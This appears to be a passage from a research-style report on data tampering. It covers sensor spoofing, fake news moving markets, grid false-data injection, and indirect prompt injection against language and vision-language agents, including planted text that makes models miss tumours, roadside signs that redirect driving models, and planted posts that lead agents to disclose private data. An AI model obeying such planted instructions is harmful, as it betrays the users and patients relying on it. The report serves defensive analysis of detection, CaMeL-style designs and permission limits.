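Even at the strictest limit in the table, the check misses most changes of 1°C or less, which can be enough to decide a bet on an individual whole degree. No choice of multiple removes this weakness, so it would help to make the bets depend less on any single reading.

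A daily maximum is especially easy to distort because one brief peak can set it. If the bets had used the highest one-hour average instead, even 12 minutes of the full 5°C rise on 15 April would have added only 1°C to that hour's average. If the air had otherwise stayed at 16.9°C, the average would have been about 17.9°C. The afternoon, when the station had reached 18.8°C, would probably still have set the day's maximum.

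Polymarket has tried averaging on its five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin. Suspected manipulators had moved that price by trading Bitcoin itself just before the bets settled. In August 2026 Polymarket stopped settling these bets on a single price, and it soon moved to an average over the final 60 seconds. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) had identified 921 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $7.4 million in suspect five-minute periods in the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

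That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the researchers picked the accounts for their high profits in the first period, some of which may have been luck. But they also found that late bursts of trading against the favoured side no longer changed the result more often than normal. Averaging evidently removed most of the incentive. It would help less if somebody could warm a thermometer for hours, so weather bets would still need several stations.

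### The false Associated Press message of 2013

Financial markets had already reacted to a false report from a single trusted source. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Within about two minutes the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by roughly 1%. The companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within minutes as AP and the White House denied the report, but investors who had sold at the bottom missed the recovery.

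Many commentators blamed trading programs that scan the news for alarming words. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but a person can also read a short message and sell within two minutes. Other programs sell because prices are falling, and buyers may withdraw until they know more. Automated trading very probably sped up the fall, but the index figures can't show how much of the drop came from programs that scanned the message.

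The post came from AP's real account, so checking the sender would not have exposed it as false. However, AP had not sent the story to its news wire, and reporters at the White House had heard no explosions. A program that waited for either source to confirm the post would not have sold on the false news, but it would have sold later than its competitors if the attack had been real.

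## Instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that a language model reads. It can change what the system tries to do, as well as the information it acts on. If a user asks an AI agent to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the agent may forward them. The false Associated Press message misled traders and their programs, but a program written to sell on bad news was still doing what it was written to do.

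Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. In SQL injection, the attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs the text.

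Language models have no such separation. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. A vision-language model can also read words in pictures, so a scan or photograph can carry an instruction too. Developers mark which parts of the input are data and train models to give the user's request priority. Both measures make attacks harder, but the model processes the marks the same way it processes the document, and nothing outside the model enforces the boundary.

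### Planted text in cancer images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted text could make a model overlook cancer. The study used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant tumours, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and stained tissue slides. The models had to describe each image and fill in a template, and a physician judged whether the answer had missed the tumour.

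The researchers planted text meant to make the model report no disease. They put it in the written request, in the image itself, or in another image that the model received just before. They tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, and repeated every query three times. They left out Gemini 1.5 because its built-in restrictions blocked radiology images.

| Model | Tumours missed without planted text | Tumours missed with planted text |
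|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The paper reports 594 attacks in total, but the planned design would have produced 648, and the groups behind the percentages in the right-hand column add up to 509. These discrepancies matter little because the differences between the columns are so large. The exact percentages are uncertain, though, because all the answers concern the same 18 images.

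None of these models was good enough to read scans unaided, since even the best missed 17% of tumours that were easy to see. Every image showed cancer, so the experiment did not test whether planted text could make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

In some images, the researchers made the text so faint or small that a person would probably not notice it. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, this text worked about as well as clearly visible text. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of tumours with faint text, compared with 35% with no planted text. It probably could not read the faint text, and the difference between the two rates also shows how much the results can vary with so few images.

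A doctor looking at the same images would still have seen the tumours, unlike the radiologists who read the altered Ben-Gurion scans. But a hospital would lose this safeguard if staff read the model's report without opening the images.

Clusmann and colleagues also tried two defences, separately and together. They reminded the model to behave ethically, and had a second copy look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. Neither defence worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy had to read the same image, so the planted text could mislead it too.

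The experiment was a simulation, and the researchers planted the text themselves. A real attacker would need access to the image before the model processed it, for example at an outside clinic or on the server that sends it to the hospital.

All four models date from 2024. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, tested slightly newer ones on surgical video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as finding a needle or recognising a polyp. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80% of the questions correctly without planted text and 50% when the text was visible throughout the clip. It still scored 71% to 73% when the text appeared only briefly, at the start or the end. The other three models fell to between 16% and 24% when the text stayed on screen.

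### Machines that read signs

A vehicle, drone or robot that uses a vision-language model can read any words in front of its camera, whereas the traffic-sign systems in the earlier research on cars recognise a fixed set of signs. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies robot arms that encounter written notes in their workspace and describes the attack as "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism". The attacker does not need access to the robot's software or network.

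In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited photographs of real streets and asked a vision-language model to turn a user's request into driving commands. In one scene, the user wanted to drive straight ahead, but the model turned right, following an instruction on a roadside advertisement. In another, the model drove on past a road-closed sign.

A model that ignored all text in the scene would drive past the advertisement but also into the closed road, so it has to distinguish text that applies to it from text that doesn't. The researchers added a framework that does this before the model acts, and the model then drove past the advertisement and stopped at the closed road. In a third example, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. The framework compared a written message with the people visible on the ground, classified the message as misleading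 and chose a safer site.

These are selected examples, not success rates, and the driving tests used edited pictures rather than a moving car. They show that the error is possible, but not how often a vehicle on the road would make it.

### How often attacks succeed against newer agents

The most recent detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. OpenAI used an automated attacker to place malicious instructions in third-party material. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% previously. OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker of this kind, so the result partly reflects practice on similar attacks.

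An outside company, Gray Swan, ran a different test with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions earlier in the year. The attacks covered coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But the attacks predate GPT-6 Astra's release, and people who had time to study the new model might do better.

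In a third test, an agent that was supposed to browse the web could reach only a simulated message board, where instructions encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The company also cautions that a model with no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere.

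The test conditions can matter more than the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 that newer ones have replaced, VentureBeat took the following figures from the developer's system card:

| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | None | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | None | 17.8% |
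| Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |

If every attempt on the computer had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. The success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so the attacks evidently never worked on some tasks but worked quickly on others. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, and an average can hide tasks on which the agent is easy to mislead.

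Low success rates can also matter when an attacker has many targets. At a rate of 0.21%, an attacker whose instruction reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 21 times.

### Whether anyone can fix the problem

David C thinks there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection as completely as they can fix SQL injection. The argument treats a language model as a kind of confused deputy, which is security specialists' term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. A programmer can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no built-in distinction between a request and a document that contains one.

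David C concludes that organisations should assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Filters that block known phrases offer little protection, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. Logs of failed tool calls are more useful, because attackers often need several attempts and the early failures may reveal them.

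Despite this argument, a model could learn to distinguish requests from data very reliably even though nobody built the distinction in, and OpenAI's figures suggest that training is moving in that direction. But the 99.79% figure is an average measured over a set of known attacks. No test score can provide the same assurance as a parameterised query, which blocks a whole class of attack, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

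*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. It proposes building agents with narrower abilities, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material cannot trigger a harmful action. The paper accepts most of the NCSC argument and moves the protection from the model to the software around it.

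### CaMeL: separating reading from acting

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains that CaMeL uses two language models and a layer of ordinary software.

Suppose a patient asks an agent to send a scan report to the address in a doctor's latest email. The first model, the planner, receives only the patient's request. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the report. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but it has no tools, so it cannot send anything. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the patient's files, the program stays the same because the planner never receives the email.

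Even with the models separated, a planted sentence could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the doctor's. The program would then send the report to the wrong person without any change to the plan. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the action. A hospital's policy might allow reports to go only to addresses from its own directory, so the code would block sending one to an address taken from an email.

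The labels record the provenance of the system's own data. Neither model can override the policy, because the policy is a fixed rule and not another language model. But in this example the policy would also block the doctor's genuine address, because it came from the same email.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent handles simulated tasks such as banking and messaging while planted instructions try to redirect it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. Competitors have no motive to flatter CaMeL, so this is good evidence that it is secure, at least against the attacks in the benchmark.

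The same competitors have more reason to emphasise its cost, which was high. CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Three sources give quite different figures:

| Source | Conditions | Tasks CaMeL completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller | AgentDojo, quoted second-hand | 67% |
| *SecureClaw* | No attack | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *SecureClaw* | Under attack | 195 of 629 (31%) |
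| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Policies switched on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) takes the 67% figure from earlier work but cites the wrong paper for it, so that figure needs some caution. The lower figures come from *SecureClaw* and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents another competing agent. Differences in the underlying models, task selection and adapted code could all contribute to the gap.

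The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and about as many as CaMeL did with them off. This suggests that CaMeL's drop in completed tasks comes mostly from the policies rather than the separation into two models. A different system with similar policies completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks without them and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on.

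Some of these tasks inherently conflict with the policies. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the email has to determine what the agent does. A rule that stops every instruction in an email from having an effect would also block this task. *The LLMbda Calculus* handles some of these cases with endorsement, which lets a programmer specify when untrusted data may count as trusted. This makes many of the blocked tasks possible again but gives up some security.

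Tallam and Miller propose reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as bank transfers. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check. They also warn that users who have to confirm too many actions start approving them without reading.

CaMeL has other limits. It trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection if someone persuades the user to paste in a malicious one. It does not check the text the agent shows the user, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction that the user might then follow. A program can also leak information indirectly, for instance when an observer can infer a secret number from how many times a step repeats. Running two models takes longer and costs more, and someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

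### Limiting what an agent may do

A simpler defence is to give an agent fewer permissions. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

The permissions must come from software that the model cannot override. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this with seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other software may access). The researchers ran AgentDojo's agents in two configurations, one with access to every function and one with access only to the functions its task needed. The model saw the same list of functions in both, so the researchers could attribute the drop between them to the kernel and not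 to a change in what the model had read.

Strict limits can make an agent nearly useless. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, testing each defence against 576 attacks with a DeepSeek model as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Warnings added to the model's instructions | 1.9% | 87.7% |
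| The researchers' own checks on actions | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Filter that restricts the available tools | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The filter stopped all 576 attacks, but the agent completed fewer than a third as many tasks as it did without a defence. With that number of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.7%. Adding warnings more than halved the number of successful attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, but it still depended on the model following them.

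The researchers' own checks let three attacks through, all of which changed a password. The checks also had a gap, because they looked for a field called "recipient" while the benchmark's email tool used "recipients". Clever wording does not change how a fixed rule works, but the rule covers only the actions its author thought to include.

### False results without an instruction

An input can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. An agent that settled bets on the Paris thermometer would have paid the wrong people while doing exactly what its user had asked. CaMeL would correctly record that the reading came from the weather station. Its policies determine which data may affect an action, but they would not detect that the air around the sensor had been unusually warm.

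In part of the surgical study, Zhang and colleagues tested false statements of this kind on ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without. They overlaid each clip with text that stated the opposite and stayed on screen throughout. The table gives the share of clips that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Bleeding, no text | Bleeding, false text | No bleeding, no text | No bleeding, false text |
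|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

The models usually could have rejected the statement, because the video showed whether the patient was bleeding. Across the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that text in a video conflicted with the rest, but the models often accepted such text. Qwen 2.5-VL accepted the false report of bleeding in nearly every clip.

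The researchers also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text made these answers less accurate, so it seems to have affected how the models described the video as well as what they concluded. Reasoning in steps did not reliably protect the models. On clips with bleeding and false text, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

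These models answered questions about video and did not call any tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent that receives a false search result or sensor reading. Such an agent might do worse, because a tool often returns a single number with no picture to compare it with, but it might do better if it can consult a second source.

An agent may notice when a tool returns nothing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable, and measured how often their final answers failed to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. But a plausible false result doesn't give an agent the obvious warning that a missing result or a jammed navigation signal does.

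## What the cases show about detection

In most of the seven cases, something other than the data itself could have exposed the tampering.

| Case | Where the data changed | Access needed | Whom it deceived | Status | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans with tumours added or removed | Between the scanner and the radiologist | A connection inside the hospital network | Radiologists and a screening model | Laboratory test of the images, field test of the network | Signature made at the scanner |
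| AI-generated X-rays | Nowhere, because no recording existed | An image generator and someone who accepts the file | Radiologists and AI models | Laboratory | Hospital signature, or a request to the hospital for the original |
| Satellite picture of the Bahrain base | In a copy of an archive image | A public image and a social media account | Readers, in unknown numbers | Real incident | Comparison with the dated archive image |
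| Laser signals aimed at LiDAR | At the sensor | A clear view of the car from the roadside | Detection software | Laboratory and field tests | Comparison with a camera or radar, or a search for gaps in the point cloud |
| False satellite-navigation signals | At the receiver's antenna | A radio transmitter within range | Receivers, connected systems and sometimes crews | Real incidents | Comparison with inertial navigation, radar or ground beacons |
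| Paris thermometer | Apparently in the air around the sensor | Apparently a visit to the weather station | An automated payout rule | Suspected real incident | Comparison with neighbouring stations |
| Text planted in images and documents | In the material the model read | A way to put text in front of the model | Language models | Laboratory | A person looking at the image, or fixed limits on the agent's actions |

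Nobody altered a model in any of these cases, and most of the attacks did not require knowledge of one. The Ben-Gurion software was trained on lung scans without using the screening model, yet that model classified every scan with an added tumour as cancerous. The laser and planted-text attacks are partial exceptions, because their success varied widely between models.

The cases differ most in whether the data was already false when the sensor recorded it. Lasers, radio transmitters and (apparently) a heat source changed what the sensors measured, so signing the data would have certified false values. The CT scans and the Bahrain picture were genuine recordings that somebody later altered, so comparing them with the originals, or with the originals' signed fingerprints, would expose the changes.

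A human reviewer would have helped with the laser and the planted text, but much less with the altered CT scans and synthetic X-rays, which deceived specialists. The public may find satellite images even harder to judge. Symeon Papadopoulos, who studies media verification at the Greek research institute CERTH, told DW that most people have so little experience with them that probably nobody would notice if a small detail were changed.

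The satellite, navigation and thermometer cases came to light because someone checked independent records that already existed. Hallali, the meteorologist in the Paris case, told Insurance Journal that he spotted the spike so quickly because he was already watching the station for his company's insurance work.

Few outsiders monitor a hospital's archive, so altered scans are probably less likely to be discovered than altered weather readings. The list of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to where tampering is common.

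### When almost every alarm is false

A hospital could try to make up for the lack of outside observers by running a forensic detector on every scan. Suppose, for illustration, that it stores 100,000 scans a year, of which 10 are altered, and that its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

On average, the detector flags 9.5 of the 10 altered scans and 5% of the 99,990 authentic ones, which is about 5,000, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. The staff would receive about 14 alarms a day but find an altered scan only once every five or six weeks.

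The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

On a test set that is half fake, p is 0.5 and 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Its alarms are less reliable in the hospital because there are 9,999 authentic scans for every altered one, and each could trigger a false alarm.

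Better sensitivity would hardly help. A detector that caught all 10 altered scans would raise, on average, only half a true alarm more each year, and the 5,000 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To be 95% confident that a detector had reached that rate, its developers would need to run it on more than 31,000 authentic scans without a single false alarm.

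*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for software that detects computer intruders. The example is a small office network that logs a million events a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught every one of those events and wrongly flagged one ordinary event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of the intruders' events, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. But if it wrongly flagged one ordinary event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every event caused by intruders.

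Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems far more than sensitivity does, and expected staff to learn quickly to ignore alarms that were usually wrong. Axelsson also mentions security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms. Axelsson's base rate was an assumption, like the one for the hospital, but the conclusion holds for any base rate that is low enough.

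Detection software can do well on a test set and still raise mostly false alarms where fakes are rare. In a recent product announcement, AI or Not (2026), which sells detection software, reported that its product caught every synthetic X-ray in the public image set from Tordjman's X-ray study and was 95% accurate overall. All its errors were therefore false alarms. If half of the set was authentic, as in the study itself, the software wrongly flagged 10% of the authentic X-rays. At that rate, in an archive with 10 fakes among 100,000 X-rays, it would catch all 10 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one flagged X-ray in 1,000 would be fake.

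A detector's false positive rate also depends on what it counts as one input. The 80 CT scans in the first Ben-Gurion trial contained 17,941 cross-sections, or about 224 each. A detector that judged each cross-section separately, with a false positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag about two in an average authentic scan. If its errors were independent, about one authentic scan in ten would have no flags. Errors in neighbouring cross-sections are probably correlated, which would leave more scans without flags, but the false positive rate for single images still can't be used as the rate for whole scans.

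An alarm is much more likely to be correct where tampering is common. If one flight in ten over a conflict zone received false navigation signals, 68% of alarms from a detector with the hospital detector's error rates would be correct. A hospital could also raise the share of tampered scans among those it tests by running the detector only on scans that conflict with other evidence, such as a scan showing a large tumour that a biopsy failed to find. It would then miss altered scans that no other evidence contradicted.

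### Adding a second detector

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two detectors flag the same scan. The effect is easiest to calculate using odds, the number of altered scans for each authentic one. An alarm multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 95/5, or 19, for the hospital's detector.

Before any alarm, the odds that a scan has been altered are 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. One alarm raises them to 19 to 9,999. If an independent detector of the same quality also flags the scan, the odds become 361 to 9,999, or a probability of about 3.5%. In a year, both detectors would flag about 9 altered scans and 250 authentic ones. Requiring both to flag a scan would remove 95% of the hospital's false alarms, but the hospital would miss about one altered scan in ten instead of one in twenty.

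| Share of scans that are altered | Chance of tampering after one alarm | After alarms from two independent detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

A third independent detector would raise the 3.5% to about 41%, and a fourth would raise it to 93%, but requiring all four to agree would reduce overall sensitivity to 81%.

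These figures depend on the two detectors making errors independently. Among authentic scans, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and among altered scans, the same must be true of misses.

Two neural networks trained on the same images will probably break this condition. If both react to irregular noise, for example, both will tend to flag authentic scans from an older scanner that produces unusually grainy images. If the second network repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 2,500 remain, and the chance of tampering after two alarms is about 0.4% instead of 3.5%. If it repeats all of them, its agreement adds no information. The two networks will also tend to miss the same forgeries, because neither will flag an image forged with software that leaves none of the traces they look for.

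Checks that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to make independent errors. A network that examines noise and a comparison with the patient's scan from last year can both be wrong, but usually for different reasons. For cars, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) suggests fitting redundant LiDAR units, because deceiving all of them at once is harder. But two units of the same model would share the same weaknesses, whereas a camera has different ones. Cameras can also be deceived. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a projector displayed false traffic signs and a vehicle interpreted them as real.

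The extra evidence also has to influence the decision. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how a laser that removes an object from LiDAR data could lead to a collision. One condition in that sequence is that LiDAR dominates the car's sensor fusion.

### Readings that agree and are still false

Engineers who run pipelines and power grids systematically cross-check their sensor readings. They use a physical model to calculate how the readings should fit together, then examine the residual, which is the difference between the actual and calculated readings. A large residual means at least one reading is probably wrong.

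A simple example is two pipes that join into one, with a meter on each of the three. Water doesn't disappear, so the flow in the joined pipe minus the flows in the other two should be zero.

| Readings in litres per second | First pipe | Second pipe | Total | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All meters correct | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| First meter false | 40 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| First meter and total both false | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

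When only the first meter is wrong, the residual reveals an error but doesn't identify the faulty meter. When the first meter and the total are wrong by the same amount, the readings match a possible flow, though not the actual one. They again fit the model perfectly, so the check doesn't detect the error.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, an expanded version of a 2009 conference paper, proved a general theorem of this kind. A grid's control centre collects readings from many meters and estimates the state of the whole grid from them. In the simplified model that engineers often use, the readings are

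z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and e is ordinary meter error. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the size of the residual z − Hx̂ exceeds a limit. If the meters' errors follow a bell curve, engineers can calculate the limit that gives a chosen false alarm rate.

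According to the theorem, if the combined change to the readings matches what the model would give for a change in the state, the residual stays exactly the same. The estimate moves to the false state and no alarm sounds. Stricter limits don't help, because the tampering adds nothing to the residual. Separately, the check must allow for ordinary meter error, so it also lets through tampering of about that size.

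Such tampering would be difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker would also have to change readings from meters that often stand in guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. They tested their result in simulations of standard test grids, using a linear model, an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026) report in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual-based checks can fail in the same way with the fuller, nonlinear model, and they call for defences that do more than check whether readings are consistent.

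One such defence is to protect some of the meters. Suppose an attacker can change the readings of the first pipe's meter and the total meter, and the water company then secures the total meter against tampering. The total stays at 50, so the false reading of 40 produces a residual of −10 again. Protecting one meter restores detection here because the false readings could agree only if that meter changed too.

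Protecting only the meter that measures the total would not stop someone who could change both of the other meters, since different flows in the two pipes can add up to the same total. To rule out all false readings that agree with each other, it must be possible to calculate every flow from the protected meters alone, which takes two meters in this example. For power grids, Liu and colleagues cite work by Bobba and others on the minimum number of meters to protect. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews other ways to decide which meters are most important to protect when money is limited.

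Liu and colleagues also cite a method by Kosut and others that uses prior knowledge of which states are likely. For example, an overnight jump in a pipe's flow from 30 to 40 litres per second may be physically possible but unusual for that pipe. Comparing changes in the Paris thermometer's readings with its usual changes uses the same idea.

The built-in check in a satellite-navigation receiver is a residual test, so the theorem also explains why consistent spoofing gets past it. An inertial system that GPS doesn't correct corresponds to the protected meter.

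### When half the sensors are false

Noticing that readings conflict is easier than working out which ones are correct. Suppose four thermometers hang in one room, and two read 17°C while the others read 22°C. If two of them could be false, there is no way to tell from the readings which pair is correct. With five thermometers and at most two false ones, the correct readings agree and outnumber the false ones.

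Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that this limit also applies to systems that change over time and whose sensors measure different things. No method can guarantee recovery of the true state if half or more of the sensors are corrupted. A system with five or six sensors can therefore tolerate at most two corrupted ones, and one with seven or eight at most three.

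Their model has two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The first equation describes how the state x changes from one moment to the next, and the second gives the sensor readings y. The term e is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. A receiver can correct q corrupted sensors if and only if any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two starting states produced different readings on only 2q sensors, an attacker could corrupt half of those sensors in one case and the other half in the other case to make the readings identical, and the receiver could not tell the two states apart.

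The three meters in the pipe example can correct fewer false readings than the limit of one half suggests. To correct one false reading, any change in flow would have to alter more than two readings, but a change in the first pipe alters only two, its own and the total. The meters can therefore detect one false reading but not correct it. Three thermometers in the same room could correct one, because a change in temperature would alter all three readings. In one of the grid simulations by Liu and colleagues, falsifying 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to make a chosen value in the estimate wrong without raising an alarm.

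Fawzi and colleagues showed that almost all systems reach the limit if the receiver monitors them for long enough. As the state develops, its parts influence one another, so sensors in different places begin to carry information about the same things. "Almost all" here means that a system with randomly chosen numbers would reach the limit with certainty. Engineers don't choose numbers at random, and two pipes with a steady flow are one of the exceptions. Calculating how many corrupted sensors a particular system can tolerate can also be very slow. The direct method may have to examine every possible group of sensors, and 30 sensors form more than a billion groups.

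The result assumes that the system is linear and that the receiver knows exactly how it behaves. It also assumes that the attacker has corrupted a fixed set of sensors and that the receiver doesn't know which. The false values from those sensors can be anything, as can the true state of the system. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes a fixed, unknown set of corrupted sensors and arbitrary false values.

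Relaxing these assumptions can help the defender. If one of the four thermometers is in a tamper-proof box, its reading shows which of the two pairs to trust. Facts about the room can also show this, for instance that its heating can't reach 22°C. Fawzi and colleagues mention that limits on the possible states could be used this way, but they don't pursue the idea.

The number p is also easy to overestimate. A ship's chart display, its autopilot and the position it broadcasts may all take their data from one GPS receiver, in which case their agreement is evidence from only one sensor.

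### What each kind of check can prove

Forensic detection, signatures and cross-checks answer different questions, so a pass from one of them can't replace another.

| Check | If the data passes | If the data fails | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detection | The detector found none of the traces it looks for | The data resembles known forgeries | Whether a new kind of forgery got past it, and whether the content is true |
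| Digital signature | The holder of the key signed exactly this data | The data changed after signing, or the signature or certificate is invalid | Whether the data was right when the holder signed it |
| Cross-check | The sources agree about the same fact | At least one source is wrong, or they measured different things | Which source is wrong, or whether all of them are |

Forensic detection needs only the file, which makes it the only option for an anonymous picture or an old archive. It gives a probability, and which methods work depends on the kind of data. A digital camera, for example, leaves a faint noise pattern in every photograph, so investigators can look for areas where the pattern is missing. Mirsky and colleagues tried one such method on their altered CT scans, but it didn't work without adaptation because reconstructing a CT image alters the noise. Methods that look for irregular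 compression don't help either, because hospitals don't usually compress their scans.

A signature check can reach the very low false positive rates that forensic detectors can't, and Mirsky and colleagues consider signing at the scanner the best way to detect their own attack. Some of the base-rate problem remains, however. Suppose the hospital signs all 100,000 scans and 1% fail the check because of expired certificates or harmless changes to the file. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, and with only 10 altered scans, about 1% of alarms are correct. Good software can distinguish most of these failures from tampering, because the fingerprint of an unchanged image still matches after the certificate has expired. If only one authentic scan in 10,000 has a fingerprint that doesn't match, half of the mismatch alarms are correct.

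A cross-check is the only one of the three that tests whether the data is true, but sources can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. A tumour, for example, can grow between two scans. The number of sources matters too. If the Paris airport had had one neighbouring station instead of several, an investigator would have known that the two thermometers disagreed but not which one was wrong.

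Planted instructions fit this scheme badly because an instruction is neither true nor false. An email from a colleague's hijacked account can carry a valid signature, pass a forensic check as ordinary writing and contain only correct facts, and still tell the agent to forward a file. Cross-checking against a second measurement could expose a planted claim that a patient has no tumour, but a command has no measurement to check it against. For a command, it is more useful to check whether the source has the authority to give it.

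## What an agent should do before acting on input it cannot verify

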